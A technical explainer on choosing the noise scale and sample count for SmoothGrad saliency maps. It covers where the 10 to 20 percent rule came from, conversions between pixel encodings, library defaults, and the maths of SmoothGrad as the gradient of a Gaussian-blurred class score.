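# Choosing the noise scale and sample count for SmoothGrad saliency maps

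## SmoothGrad and the original 10 to 20 percent rule

SmoothGrad is a method for explaining how a neural network classifies images. It produces a saliency map, in which the brightness of each pixel is meant to show how strongly that pixel influences the network's score for a class. The simplest saliency maps use the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels, and they tend to look like scattered specks. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps, which usually gives a cleaner result. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *SmoothGrad* (2017).

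The user has to choose the noise scale σ, which is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and the sample count n, which is the number of noisy copies. The usual advice is to set σ to 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and use about 50 copies. Both figures come from the 2017 SmoothGrad paper, where they were chosen by looking at maps.

### The class score and its gradient

For an image x, a classifier computes a score S_c(x) for each class c and picks the class with the highest score. The score is usually the logit, the network's raw output before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this score both to synthesise images typical of a class and to draw saliency maps. For synthesis, they preferred it to the class's probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes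 fall.

Simonyan and colleagues motivated the gradient map with a linear model. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

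The vanilla gradient takes a single backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three.

A derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change, so a feature can matter a great deal to the decision and still have a small derivative if the score has already levelled off. The more visible problem is that gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues showed a gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle and called its match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best".

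They suggested that the derivative fluctuates sharply with very small changes to the image. The network's components make this plausible. A ReLU, the most common activation function in image networks, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, so its derivative is either one or zero. A max-pooling layer sends the gradient only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) writes the gradient as a sum over all paths from a pixel to the output. The weights along each path stay constant, but the ReLU and pooling derivatives depend on the input, so a slight change in the image can switch whole paths on or off.

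To check for such fluctuations, Smilkov and colleagues took one pixel in one image, drew a single noise pattern with a standard deviation of 0.01, and moved gradually from the clean image to the noisy one. The two endpoints looked the same to a human and the network classified every image on the path correctly, but the pixel's red, green and blue derivatives changed a lot, even relative to the largest derivative in the gradient. Because this is a single example, it illustrates the conjecture more than it tests it. Smilkov and colleagues called their case a "plausibility argument" and acknowledged that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

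The SmoothGrad paper also left open that the specks might faithfully describe what the network does. Later evidence gives that possibility some support. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how smooth a version of ReLU they used, with ten random seeds on each of four image sets. On average, the sharper the activation function, the more fine-grained detail the gradient maps contained. On their account, the grain reflects sharp transitions in the learned function, and SmoothGrad explains a smoother stand-in for that function. Both groups agree that the function is jagged, but they disagree about whether a user should want to see this, which bears directly on how much noise to add.

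### The formula

Smilkov and colleagues proposed replacing the gradient at x with an average of the gradients around x. Nobody can compute that average exactly in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so SmoothGrad estimates it by random sampling:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

In practice the steps are:

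1. Draw a noise pattern ε, with an independent Gaussian value of mean zero and standard deviation σ for every pixel and channel.
2. Add it to the original image.
3. Compute the gradient of the score for class c at the noisy image, keeping the same class throughout.
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are n gradient maps.
5. Average the maps, pixel by pixel.

SmoothGrad doesn't change the network, but it requires n gradient computations, whereas the vanilla map requires one. With σ = 0, every copy is the original image, so the result is the vanilla gradient. σ sets the neighbourhood over which the method averages, and n determines how close the estimate comes to the true average over that neighbourhood. The remaining random difference is the Monte Carlo error.

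Step 5 averages signed derivatives, so if a pixel's derivative is +3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, the average is 0. Taking absolute values first would give 3, and squaring first would give 9. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, but that this is no longer true if you take absolute values before averaging. Their survey nonetheless writes SmoothGrad with the absolute value inside the average.

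*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the open-source code for SmoothGrad squares each gradient by default, a step the 2017 paper does not describe. The benchmark paper calls this variant SmoothGrad-Squared and tests it separately. Running the code with default settings may therefore give a different quantity from the one in the formula, and a noise level that suits one may not suit the other.

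### Where the two rules came from

Smilkov and colleagues ran most of their 2017 experiments on Inception v3, a convolutional network, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They also used a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They expressed the noise as a fraction of the input range, α = σ / (x_max − x_min), here called the noise level. Converting that fraction into the units a particular network receives takes some care.

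The noise rule is based on a figure that shows saliency maps for five ImageNet photographs of gazelles at several noise levels, starting from the vanilla gradient at 0 percent. Each smoothed map averages 50 samples. Smilkov and colleagues judged that noise of 10 to 20 percent "seems to balance" the sharpness of the map against keeping the structure of the original image. They added that this range gives generally good results for Inception but that the ideal noise level depends on the input, a qualification later users often drop. A companion figure varies the noise for five MNIST digits, with 100 samples per map. Smilkov and colleagues recommended no separate range for digits.

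"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" also tested the sample count, n, on Inception with the noise held at 10 percent. As expected, the maps became smoother as n grew, but there was little apparent change beyond 50.

Both rules are based on visual judgment. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that quantitative evaluation of saliency maps was still an unsolved problem. They also inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a reference image. The benefit was largest for objects on a uniform background. Because it compared different methods, this inspection isn't evidence that 10 percent noise is better than 5 or 30 percent.

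The noise figure shows photographs of only one class. The sample-size figure covers only the low end of the recommended noise range, so the experiments don't show whether 50 copies are also enough at 20 percent.

Resemblance to the original image is also a weaker criterion for choosing a setting than it looks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, which preserves the image's structure very well without using the model or its training data. They found some of the maps strikingly similar to the detector's output. Gradient maps and their SmoothGrad versions did change substantially when they retrained a network on random labels, so the method does respond to what the network has learned.

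Later work has nonetheless adopted these numbers, with some changes. The *Saliency Library* from Google's PAIR research group defaults to 15 percent noise and 25 samples, half the count at which the 2017 paper reported no further change. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 20 percent noise and about 50 samples, based partly on its own experiments and partly on the 2017 recommendation. Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 samples and credited that number to the SmoothGrad paper, which does not recommend it.

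### Display steps that change how sharp a map looks

SmoothGrad's averaged derivatives have to be converted into an image to be viewed, and Smilkov and colleagues found that how this is done can greatly affect the impression the image makes. They chose their settings by looking at such images, so the evidence for those settings depends partly on the conversion.

The first choice is whether to keep the gradient's sign. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the class score. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive value is a meaningful signal for the class. On ImageNet, taking absolute values gave clearer pictures. The SmoothGrad paper suggests this is because the sign there depends on context, since a ball produces negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. PAIR's library has one function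 that combines the absolute values of the colour channels into a single greyscale map and another that keeps the sign and uses a scale from −1 to 1.

A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and if the brightness scale runs up to the largest of them, the map can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore capped the values at the 99th percentile, so the top 1 percent of pixels (about 890 in the 299 × 299 images that Inception v3 normally takes) all appear at full brightness. A lower cap brightens more of the map, and a viewer may easily mistake this for an effect of the noise setting.

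PAIR's greyscale function then rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, so two maps with the same pattern look identical even if one has gradients ten times smaller. A row of these maps at increasing noise levels therefore cannot show whether the gradients are shrinking overall.

Some methods also multiply the saliency map by the input image. This tends to give crisper pictures, but some of the crispness may come from edges in the image itself. Also, a pixel with the value zero always gets zero saliency, however much it affects the network's output.

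### Measures that replace the eye

Later researchers have mostly judged maps with numbers, and two common measures compare one map with another. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of the two maps and equals 1 when the maps are identical. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The result can depend on whether one takes absolute values first. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers of a network, the rank correlation between the old and new Integrated Gradients maps fell to about zero with signs kept, but stayed high with absolute values.

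Total variation can be calculated from a single map. It is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled map scores higher than a smooth one. A low value alone doesn't show that an explanation is good, because a blank map scores zero.

Other measures test a map against the network's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the deletion and insertion scores. Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, starting with those the map ranks highest, and tracks the probability of the class. A fast drop gives a small area under the curve, which indicates a better map. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

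Images with missing pixels are unlike anything in the training data, and this alone can lower a network's accuracy. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet images, their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A network they trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Much of the drop in a deletion test may therefore occur because the images are unfamiliar to the network.

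Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, measures how badly a map predicts changes in the score. For a map Φ, a model score f and a random perturbation I of the image, it is

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\Phi - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is the change the map predicts, the second is the change that actually occurs, and lower values are better. The result depends heavily on the choice of perturbations. Yeh and colleagues proved that the vanilla gradient is the best possible map for vanishingly small changes to single pixels, so smoothing can't improve the score under that choice.

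Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity and two close relatives of insertion and deletion, which keep or remove the top-ranked features, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

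## Turning a noise percentage into a standard deviation

SmoothGrad's noise level is a percentage of a range of pixel values, so a level of 10 percent means that σ is one tenth of that range. Smilkov and colleagues did not specify whether the range runs between the extremes of one image, of the dataset or of all legal pixel values. For a low-contrast photograph, that choice can change σ fivefold. The value of σ also depends on the pixel encoding, because it must be in the units the network receives.

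### The same rule in four encodings

Image files usually store each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The original 10 to 20 percent rule, applied to the full range of possible values, gives a σ of 25.5 to 51. Many programs first divide the pixels by 255, which makes σ 0.1 to 0.2. PAIR's example notebook for Inception v3 divides by 127.5 and subtracts 1, so pixels run from −1 to 1 and σ is 0.2 to 0.4.

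PyTorch networks trained on ImageNet usually need one more preprocessing step. The program scales the pixels to between 0 and 1, then for each channel subtracts a mean (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). The lowest possible value is then −2.12, for black in the red channel, and the highest is 2.64, for white in the blue channel.

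| Encoding | Legal values | Range | σ at 10 percent | σ at 20 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | 0 to 255 | 255 | 25.5 | 51 |
| Divided by 255 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Inception v3 notebook | −1 to 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet normalisation | −2.12 to 2.64 | 4.76 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The last row is slightly off, because no single channel spans 4.76. The red, green and blue ranges are 4.37, 4.46 and 4.44, so a σ of 0.476 is about 10.7 to 10.9 percent of each channel's range. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it can explain why two careful people get slightly different values of σ from the same rule.

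All four encodings subtract some constant m from the pixel and divide by another constant s. The subtraction has no effect on the noise, and the division rescales it:

$$x' = \frac{x - m}{s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma' = \frac{\sigma}{s}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x'} = s\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

The second result means that a correct conversion leaves the saliency map unchanged except for a constant factor in each channel. If all channels share a single s, rescaling the map for display removes that factor. Using the wrong σ can change the pattern itself, because SmoothGrad then averages over a different neighbourhood of the image.

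To demonstrate that derivatives fluctuate, the SmoothGrad paper uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 but doesn't give the pixel scale. That is 1 percent of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1, but 0.5 percent if they run from −1 to 1, as in the later notebook.

### Whose minimum and maximum

If a photograph taken in fog has pixel values between 100 and 150 on the 0 to 255 scale, 10 percent noise gives a σ of 5 when the percentage is taken of the image's own range, and 25.5 when it is taken of the full scale. At 20 percent of the full scale, σ is 51, so the typical disturbance to a pixel is about as large as the difference between the photograph's darkest and brightest pixels.

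Using the image's own range therefore keeps the noise from swamping faint images, but it also makes σ depend on the two most extreme pixel values. If the foggy photograph contained one black pixel and one white pixel, its range would be 255 and σ would rise from 5 to 25.5, although the picture would look almost the same. An image of a single uniform grey has a range of zero, so it receives no noise and SmoothGrad returns the vanilla gradient.

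The noise level also depends on whether the program measures the range before or after ImageNet normalisation. Suppose the foggy photograph is pure grey, with equal red, green and blue values. After normalisation, the minimum comes from the red channel and the maximum from the blue, because normalisation shifts the channels by different amounts. The range is then 1.22, and ten percent of it corresponds to about 7 grey levels rather than 5.

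For ordinary photographs, the range of values in the dataset is practically the same as the range the file format allows. The two can differ in medical imaging, where a scanner may produce values up to 4,095 and store them in a format that allows 65,535. Ten percent noise based on the format's range would have a standard deviation of 6,554, which is higher than the brightest pixel in any scan. Using the dataset's range gives a more sensible standard deviation of 410.

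A fixed range has an advantage in experiments on many images because it gives every image the same σ. With per-image ranges, a result at "10 percent noise" averages over many noise scales, and low-contrast images get the least smoothing in absolute terms.

### What the software does by default

Some libraries take the noise level as a fraction of the range and others take the standard deviation itself, and the parameter's name doesn't always show which. In *smooth grad*, a PyTorch implementation on GitHub, `sigma` is a fraction that the code multiplies by the difference between the image's highest and lowest values.

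InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, also multiplies its fraction by each image's own range, measured after preprocessing, so a foggy photograph gets a small σ. The PyTorch library Zennit defines its noise level with the same formula as the SmoothGrad paper. The documentation of PnPXAI, an explanation toolkit, describes its parameter only as "the added noise level". PnPXAI's SmoothGrad class builds on Zennit and has the same defaults, so the value is presumably a fraction there too. Its automatic tuner can search noise levels in steps of 0.05 up to about 0.95, far beyond the original rule, and sample counts from 10 up to about 100.

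The `NoiseTunnel` class in Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, instead adds noise with the standard deviation the user supplies, regardless of the input range. The value must be a decimal number, so 25.0 works for raw pixels but 25 raises an error. SignXAI also takes an absolute standard deviation, and both libraries default to 1.0. The TensorFlow library Xplique takes an absolute value too, but its documentation recommends about 20 percent of the input range and gives the converted values as 0.2 for inputs from 0 to 1 and 0.4 for inputs from −1 to 1.

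| Library | Noise parameter | Meaning | Default | Default n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | `stdev_spread` | fraction of the input's spread | 0.15 | 25 |
| InterpretDL | `noise_amount` | fraction of each image's range | 0.1 | 50 |
| Zennit | `noise_level` | fraction of the range | 0.1 | 20 |
| PnPXAI | `noise_level` | unit not stated, presumably a fraction | 0.1 | 20 |
| Xplique | `noise` | standard deviation | 0.2 | 50 |
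| Captum | `stdevs` | standard deviation | 1.0 | 5 |
| SignXAI | `noise_scale` | standard deviation | 1.0 | 16 |

A default given as a fraction adapts at least roughly to the input encoding, whereas the relative noise level of an absolute default can vary widely with the encoding. The next table lists the two values as percentages of the legal range.

| Default σ | 0 to 255 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | ImageNet normalisation |
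| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 (Xplique) | 0.08 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent | 4.2 percent |
| 1.0 (Captum, SignXAI) | 0.4 percent | 100 percent | 50 percent | 21 percent |

Captum's default standard deviation of 1 is close to the top of the usual range for ImageNet-normalised inputs, which are common in PyTorch. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the same default equals the full distance from black to white. Captum also averages only five noisy copies by default.

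Xplique's default σ of 0.2, by contrast, adds too little noise for some Keras networks. The standard preprocessing for these networks, which include ResNet50 and VGG16, subtracts a mean from each channel but leaves the pixels on the 0 to 255 scale. On that scale, 10 percent noise requires a σ about 130 times larger. The program would still return a map, but it would probably be close to the vanilla gradient, and a user might conclude that SmoothGrad does not help.

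The Keras visualisation library tf-keras-vis sets the default noise to 0.20 but the default number of samples to 0, according to its documentation, *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*. Users who don't set the sample count therefore get no smoothing, whatever noise they choose.

### Settings in published work

Two papers from 2025 report a σ of 0.1 with 20 samples, and in both the reader has to work out what 0.1 means. One is *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which applies SmoothGrad to a different quantity from the class score: a measure of how much a training image influences a prediction. Its experiments vary around the 5 to 20 percent and 50 samples that it recommends:

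- The main examples, on the Pascal VOC photographs, use 10 percent of "the normalized pixel range" and 50 samples.
- A numerical test on the small CIFAR-10 images uses 5 percent and 30 samples.
- A comparison of three network architectures uses σ = 0.1 and 20 samples, with no unit.

The recommendation suggests that the last value, 0.1, is also a fraction. If the networks received ImageNet-normalised inputs, a fraction of 0.1 would mean a σ of 0.48, while an actual standard deviation of 0.1 would be only 2.1 percent of the range. "Normalized pixel range" could mean either 0 to 1 or the wider range after ImageNet normalisation.

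*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn to play video games and uses SmoothGrad to check results from another saliency method. It smooths the gradients of a hidden layer and gives the noise as N(0, σ²) with σ = 0.1, which reads as an absolute standard deviation. However, the researchers ran SmoothGrad with Zennit, which defaults to 20 samples and a noise level of 0.1, and Zennit treats that 0.1 as a fraction of the range. The standard deviation was therefore most likely 10 percent of the range. Someone who took the formula literally and applied it to game frames stored as 0 to 255 would use a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 255 times smaller than 10 percent of the full range (25.5).

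Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) report a much wider spread in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, which showed that an outsider can copy a classifier with far fewer queries if each answer includes a gradient. They also tried this with SmoothGrad maps in place of raw gradients. They measured σ in a different unit, the standard deviation of the dataset, and judged that 1,000 times that value gave the best maps on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, no value gave a sharp map with either of the two larger networks they tried, so they set σ equal to the dataset's standard deviation. They averaged 10 samples in the experiments, to save computing time, and 100 in the figures.

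These settings are far apart when converted into noise levels. The standard deviation of all CIFAR-10 pixel values is about a quarter of the pixel range, so the CIFAR-10 setting is roughly 25 percent noise, a little above the usual advice. The MNIST standard deviation is about 0.31 of the range, and 1,000 times that is roughly 30,000 percent noise, which would hide the digit completely.

Milli and colleagues considered the difference between their two settings qualitatively consistent with the SmoothGrad paper, which they said found a noise level of about 70 percent best for MNIST. But their two settings differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Even if 70 percent is a fair reading of the SmoothGrad paper's MNIST figure, it is only 3.5 to 7 times the ImageNet rule.

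A mismatch of units could account for part of this. If they had calculated the standard deviation on pixels from 0 to 1 but added the noise to pixels from 0 to 255, the true noise level would have been about 120 percent, much closer to 70. This is speculation, and the paper does not give the pixel encoding that would settle it. The notation is also ambiguous, because the main text gives the noise distribution as N(0, σI) and the appendix gives it as N(0, σ²I). The second argument is normally the variance, so under the first formula a σ of 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.32.

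### What a paper needs to report

The most useful number to report is the standard deviation of the noise in the units the network receives, along with the lowest and highest legal values and any means and standard deviations used for normalisation. A paper should also specify whether the noise is added before or after normalisation, and whether the program clips noisy pixels that fall outside the legal range. A percentage helps with comparison, but only if the paper gives the range it is a percentage of. If that range is computed separately for each image, the paper should also report how much σ varies across the test set.

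The name and version of the library matter because defaults differ, but they don't replace the values themselves. Reproducing the map also requires n, the quantity whose gradient the program takes (InterpretDL uses the class probability by default, not the logit) and whether it averages signed, absolute or squared gradients. All of this fits into two sentences of a methods section:

> After ImageNet normalisation, we added Gaussian noise to each channel with a standard deviation of 0.48, which is 10 percent of the range of legal values (−2.12 to 2.64). We did not clip the noisy values. Each map is the signed average of 50 gradients of the predicted class's logit.

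## How the noise scale changes what the map shows

With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad returns the exact gradient of the class score blurred by a Gaussian of width σ. The noise scale therefore determines which function the map explains, while taking more samples only reduces the Monte Carlo error.

### The gradient of a blurred score

The blurred score is the average score over all possible noisy copies of the image:

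$$S_{c,\sigma}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \int S_c(x+u)\,p_\sigma(u)\,du$$

Here p_σ is the density of the Gaussian noise. It does not depend on x, so differentiating affects only the score:

$$\nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x) = \int \nabla S_c(x+u)\,p_\sigma(u)\,du = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average that SmoothGrad estimates. According to Sarpong and Commey, the derivative can be moved inside the integral if the score is locally integrable and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU networks meet these conditions because their gradients are bounded and random noise has zero probability of moving the input exactly onto a kink. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) reach the same limit by writing SmoothGrad as a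 Monte Carlo estimate of a convolution, and conclude that σ determines the value to which the map converges.

This blurring averages the score over nearby possible images. It does not blur the photograph or the map, and SmoothGrad never mixes the derivatives of neighbouring pixels. A map can therefore stay speckled even with unlimited samples if the blurred score depends on scattered pixels.

Integration by parts gives another way to read the same quantity:

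$$\nabla S_{c,\sigma}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\varepsilon\,S_c(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

SmoothGrad gives the weights of the linear function that best fits the scores of the noisy copies, in the least-squares sense. The vanilla gradient is the slope of the tangent at x. Both are linear approximations to the network, and σ sets how local SmoothGrad's approximation is.

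Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, came to the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expanded the average as a Taylor series, which begins

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[M_c(x+\varepsilon)\right] = M_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta M_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,\Delta^2 M_c(x) + \dots$$

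where Δ adds up the second derivatives with respect to every pixel. They found no term in it that corresponds to smoothing. But this is the standard series for a Gaussian blur. The second derivative is negative at a peak and positive in a trough, so the σ² term lowers the peaks and fills the troughs. The algebra is correct and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The series is also a poor guide to ReLU networks, because away from the kinks all the higher derivatives are zero and it predicts that noise never changes the map. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are only piecewise differentiable, and they appeal to proofs that neural networks can approximate any smooth function.

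### Noise too small to leave a linear region

A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions. Within one region, each ReLU stays on or stays off and every max-pooling layer keeps selecting the same inputs, so the score is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. If all the noisy copies fall in the same region as the original image, SmoothGrad averages n identical gradients and returns the vanilla gradient, but takes n times as much computation.

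Suppose the derivative with respect to one pixel is 0 below some brightness and 1 above it, and the pixel is 0.1 above that threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad then returns the share of noisy copies in which the pixel stays above the threshold. That share is practically 1, the vanilla gradient's value, with σ = 0.02, but it falls to 0.84 with σ = 0.1 and 0.69 with σ = 0.2.

Real networks have very many of these boundaries at different distances from the image, so smoothing does not begin at a single noise scale. Smilkov and colleagues found fluctuations using noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which suggests that, at least for their image, the regions were much smaller than the usual noise.

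Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) show the constant case with a toy example in *NoiseGrad*, which proposes adding noise to a network's weights instead of its inputs. They trained a small ReLU network to separate two classes of points in the plane and drew its gradient at each point of a grid. Where the raw gradients were constant across an area, the SmoothGrad gradients were too.

*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh et al., 2020) uses linear regions to explain why very small noise fails. Averaging can only cancel fluctuations if the samples come from many regions. According to the paper, the size of a region depends on the image, so a σ large enough for one photograph may be too small for another.

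Their measurements support this less than they appear to. SmoothTaylor, the method they tested, scored worse at both very small and very large σ. However, it multiplies each noisy gradient by the difference between the original and noisy pixel values. Inside a single linear region, the gradient is constant and these differences have mean zero, so the average product tends to zero instead of the vanilla gradient. SmoothTaylor can therefore fail at small σ for a reason that does not apply to SmoothGrad.

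### Noise wide enough to erase real structure

Suppose the class score rises steadily as a pixel's brightness goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and is flat everywhere else. For a pixel at 0.5, SmoothGrad multiplies the true slope by the share of noisy copies in which the pixel stays within that range. That share is 95 percent at σ = 0.05, 68 percent at 0.1 and 38 percent at 0.2. Averaging reduces the slope by the same proportion whether the rise helps the network recognise something real or is a meaningless fluctuation of the same width.

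Wide noise can also help SmoothGrad pick up features whose effect on the score has levelled off, which the vanilla gradient misses. A pixel at 0.9 sits on the flat part, so its vanilla derivative is zero even though darkening it far enough would lower the score. At σ = 0.2, about 6 percent of the noisy copies reach the ramp, so SmoothGrad gives the pixel about 6 percent of the ramp's slope. At σ = 0.1, only about 0.1 percent of the copies reach it.

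Wider noise makes the map depend more on images unlike any photograph. Zhou and colleagues added 20 percent noise to 1,000 ImageNet images and found that 12.6 percent of the noisy pixel values fell outside the legal range. They regard these values as a source of noise in the map that extra samples can't remove. The percentage doesn't measure how far outside the range the values fall. For a completely black pixel, half of the noisy values fall below black however small σ is, but values only slightly below black probably do little harm.

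*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) tested much stronger noise and tracked the entropy of a ResNet-50's predictions, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. As noise increased, entropy rose at first, then fell on ImageNet and levelled off on Food101, a collection of food photographs, although one would expect it to keep rising towards its maximum as noise hides the image. The saliency maps looked worse once entropy stopped rising. The likely reasons, according to the paper, are that the inputs no longer resemble the training data and that larger inputs produce larger logits, which make the network overconfident.

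SmoothGrad already runs the network on every noisy copy, so a program can detect the problem earlier, with little extra computation, by averaging the class scores along with the gradients. If class c no longer has the highest average score, the map explains the score of a class that the blurred model would not predict.

### What the noise does to rapid and slow variation

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour describe both limits at once in terms of frequency. They break the score down into waves, as an audio engineer breaks down a sound. With x as the origin, and for a single pixel, the smoothed gradient is

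$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \int 2\pi i\,\omega\;\hat f(\omega)\;e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\,d\omega$$

where f̂(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency and so amplifies rapid variation. This is why small, fast wiggles in the score can dominate a vanilla gradient map. The noise multiplies each wave by a factor that falls quickly as the frequency rises. Together they act as a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies. For waves of equal strength, the peak is at ω = 1/(2πσ), so less noise moves the band towards higher frequencies.

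Frequency here means how often the score rises and falls as a pixel gets brighter. It does not refer to fine or coarse patterns across the picture. Take inputs from 0 to 1 and suppose that part of the score is sin(2πkx), which completes k cycles as the pixel goes from black to white. Its gradient is 2πk·cos(2πkx), and with unlimited samples SmoothGrad returns

$$2\pi k\cos(2\pi kx)\;e^{-2\pi^2k^2\sigma^2}$$

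For a slow component with k = 1, the exponential factor keeps 95 percent of the gradient at σ = 0.05, 82 percent at 0.1 and 45 percent at 0.2. For k = 10 it keeps 82 percent at σ = 0.01 but under 1 percent at 0.05.

These factors can reverse the order in which a map ranks two pixels. Suppose one pixel contributes a wave with k = 1 and another a wave of the same height with k = 10, both at their steepest point. In the vanilla map, the k = 10 pixel has ten times the value of the k = 1 pixel. Their values are equal at σ ≈ 0.034, and at σ = 0.05 the k = 1 pixel's value is about 13 times higher. Both rankings are valid, because the vanilla map describes the effect of a tiny change in brightness, while at 10 to 20 percent noise the band peaks between 0.8 and 1.6 cycles, so the map mostly describes how the score responds to large changes.

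SmoothGrad is less destructive than the single-pixel example suggests, because image networks usually combine many pixels. Suppose the score depends on the mean brightness of a patch of 100 pixels. Averaging 100 independent noise values makes the noise ten times smaller, so at σ = 0.2 a component with 10 cycles in the patch's mean keeps 45 percent of its gradient, while one with 10 cycles in a single pixel would keep almost none. The same holds for any pattern that spreads its weight evenly over 100 pixels, such as the contrast across an edge. This may partly explain why smoothed maps look more like objects.

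### From the network's frequencies to the grain of the map

To explain the fine and coarse patterns a viewer sees across the picture, the frequency account must link them to the network's response to brightness. In their 2025 follow-up, the study that trained networks with smoother versions of ReLU, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue that when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as they are in images, a network whose score contains more high-frequency variation will have grainier gradient maps. Their argument considers one training image and one sharp change in the score, and applies only to high frequencies.

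The follow-up measures grain as the average spatial frequency in a map. It uses the difference between the vanilla and smoothed maps as an indirect measure of the "explanation gap", which is how far the explained function has moved from the original network. The table gives its averages over 1,000 images, in units of 10⁻⁴. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Reduction |
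| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 27 percent |
| Same design with a smoother ReLU, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3 percent |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 6 percent |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | under 1 percent |

SmoothGrad changed the small ReLU network's maps a lot but hardly changed those of the same design with a smoother ReLU, as one would expect if it works by removing sharp transitions. But when Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained two vision transformers on Imagenette, the one with ReLU had slightly less grainy maps than the one with GELU, a smoother activation function, which is the opposite of what their theory predicts. They suggest that the transformer architecture matters more than the activation function.

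Two maps can be equally grainy and highlight different pixels, so a small change in grain does not mean that the map stayed the same. The indirect measure is also unnecessary for SmoothGrad. The follow-up uses it because most methods explain a function that nobody can write down, but SmoothGrad explains the blurred score, whose gradient is the smoothed map. One can therefore compare the two maps directly, as *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) does when it weighs its two criteria, stability and fidelity to the raw gradient.

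### Averaging signed, absolute or squared gradients

The analysis so far applies to signed averages, in which positive and negative derivatives can cancel. Taking the absolute value after averaging, for display, does not change this analysis. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging prevents the cancellation and therefore much of the damping.

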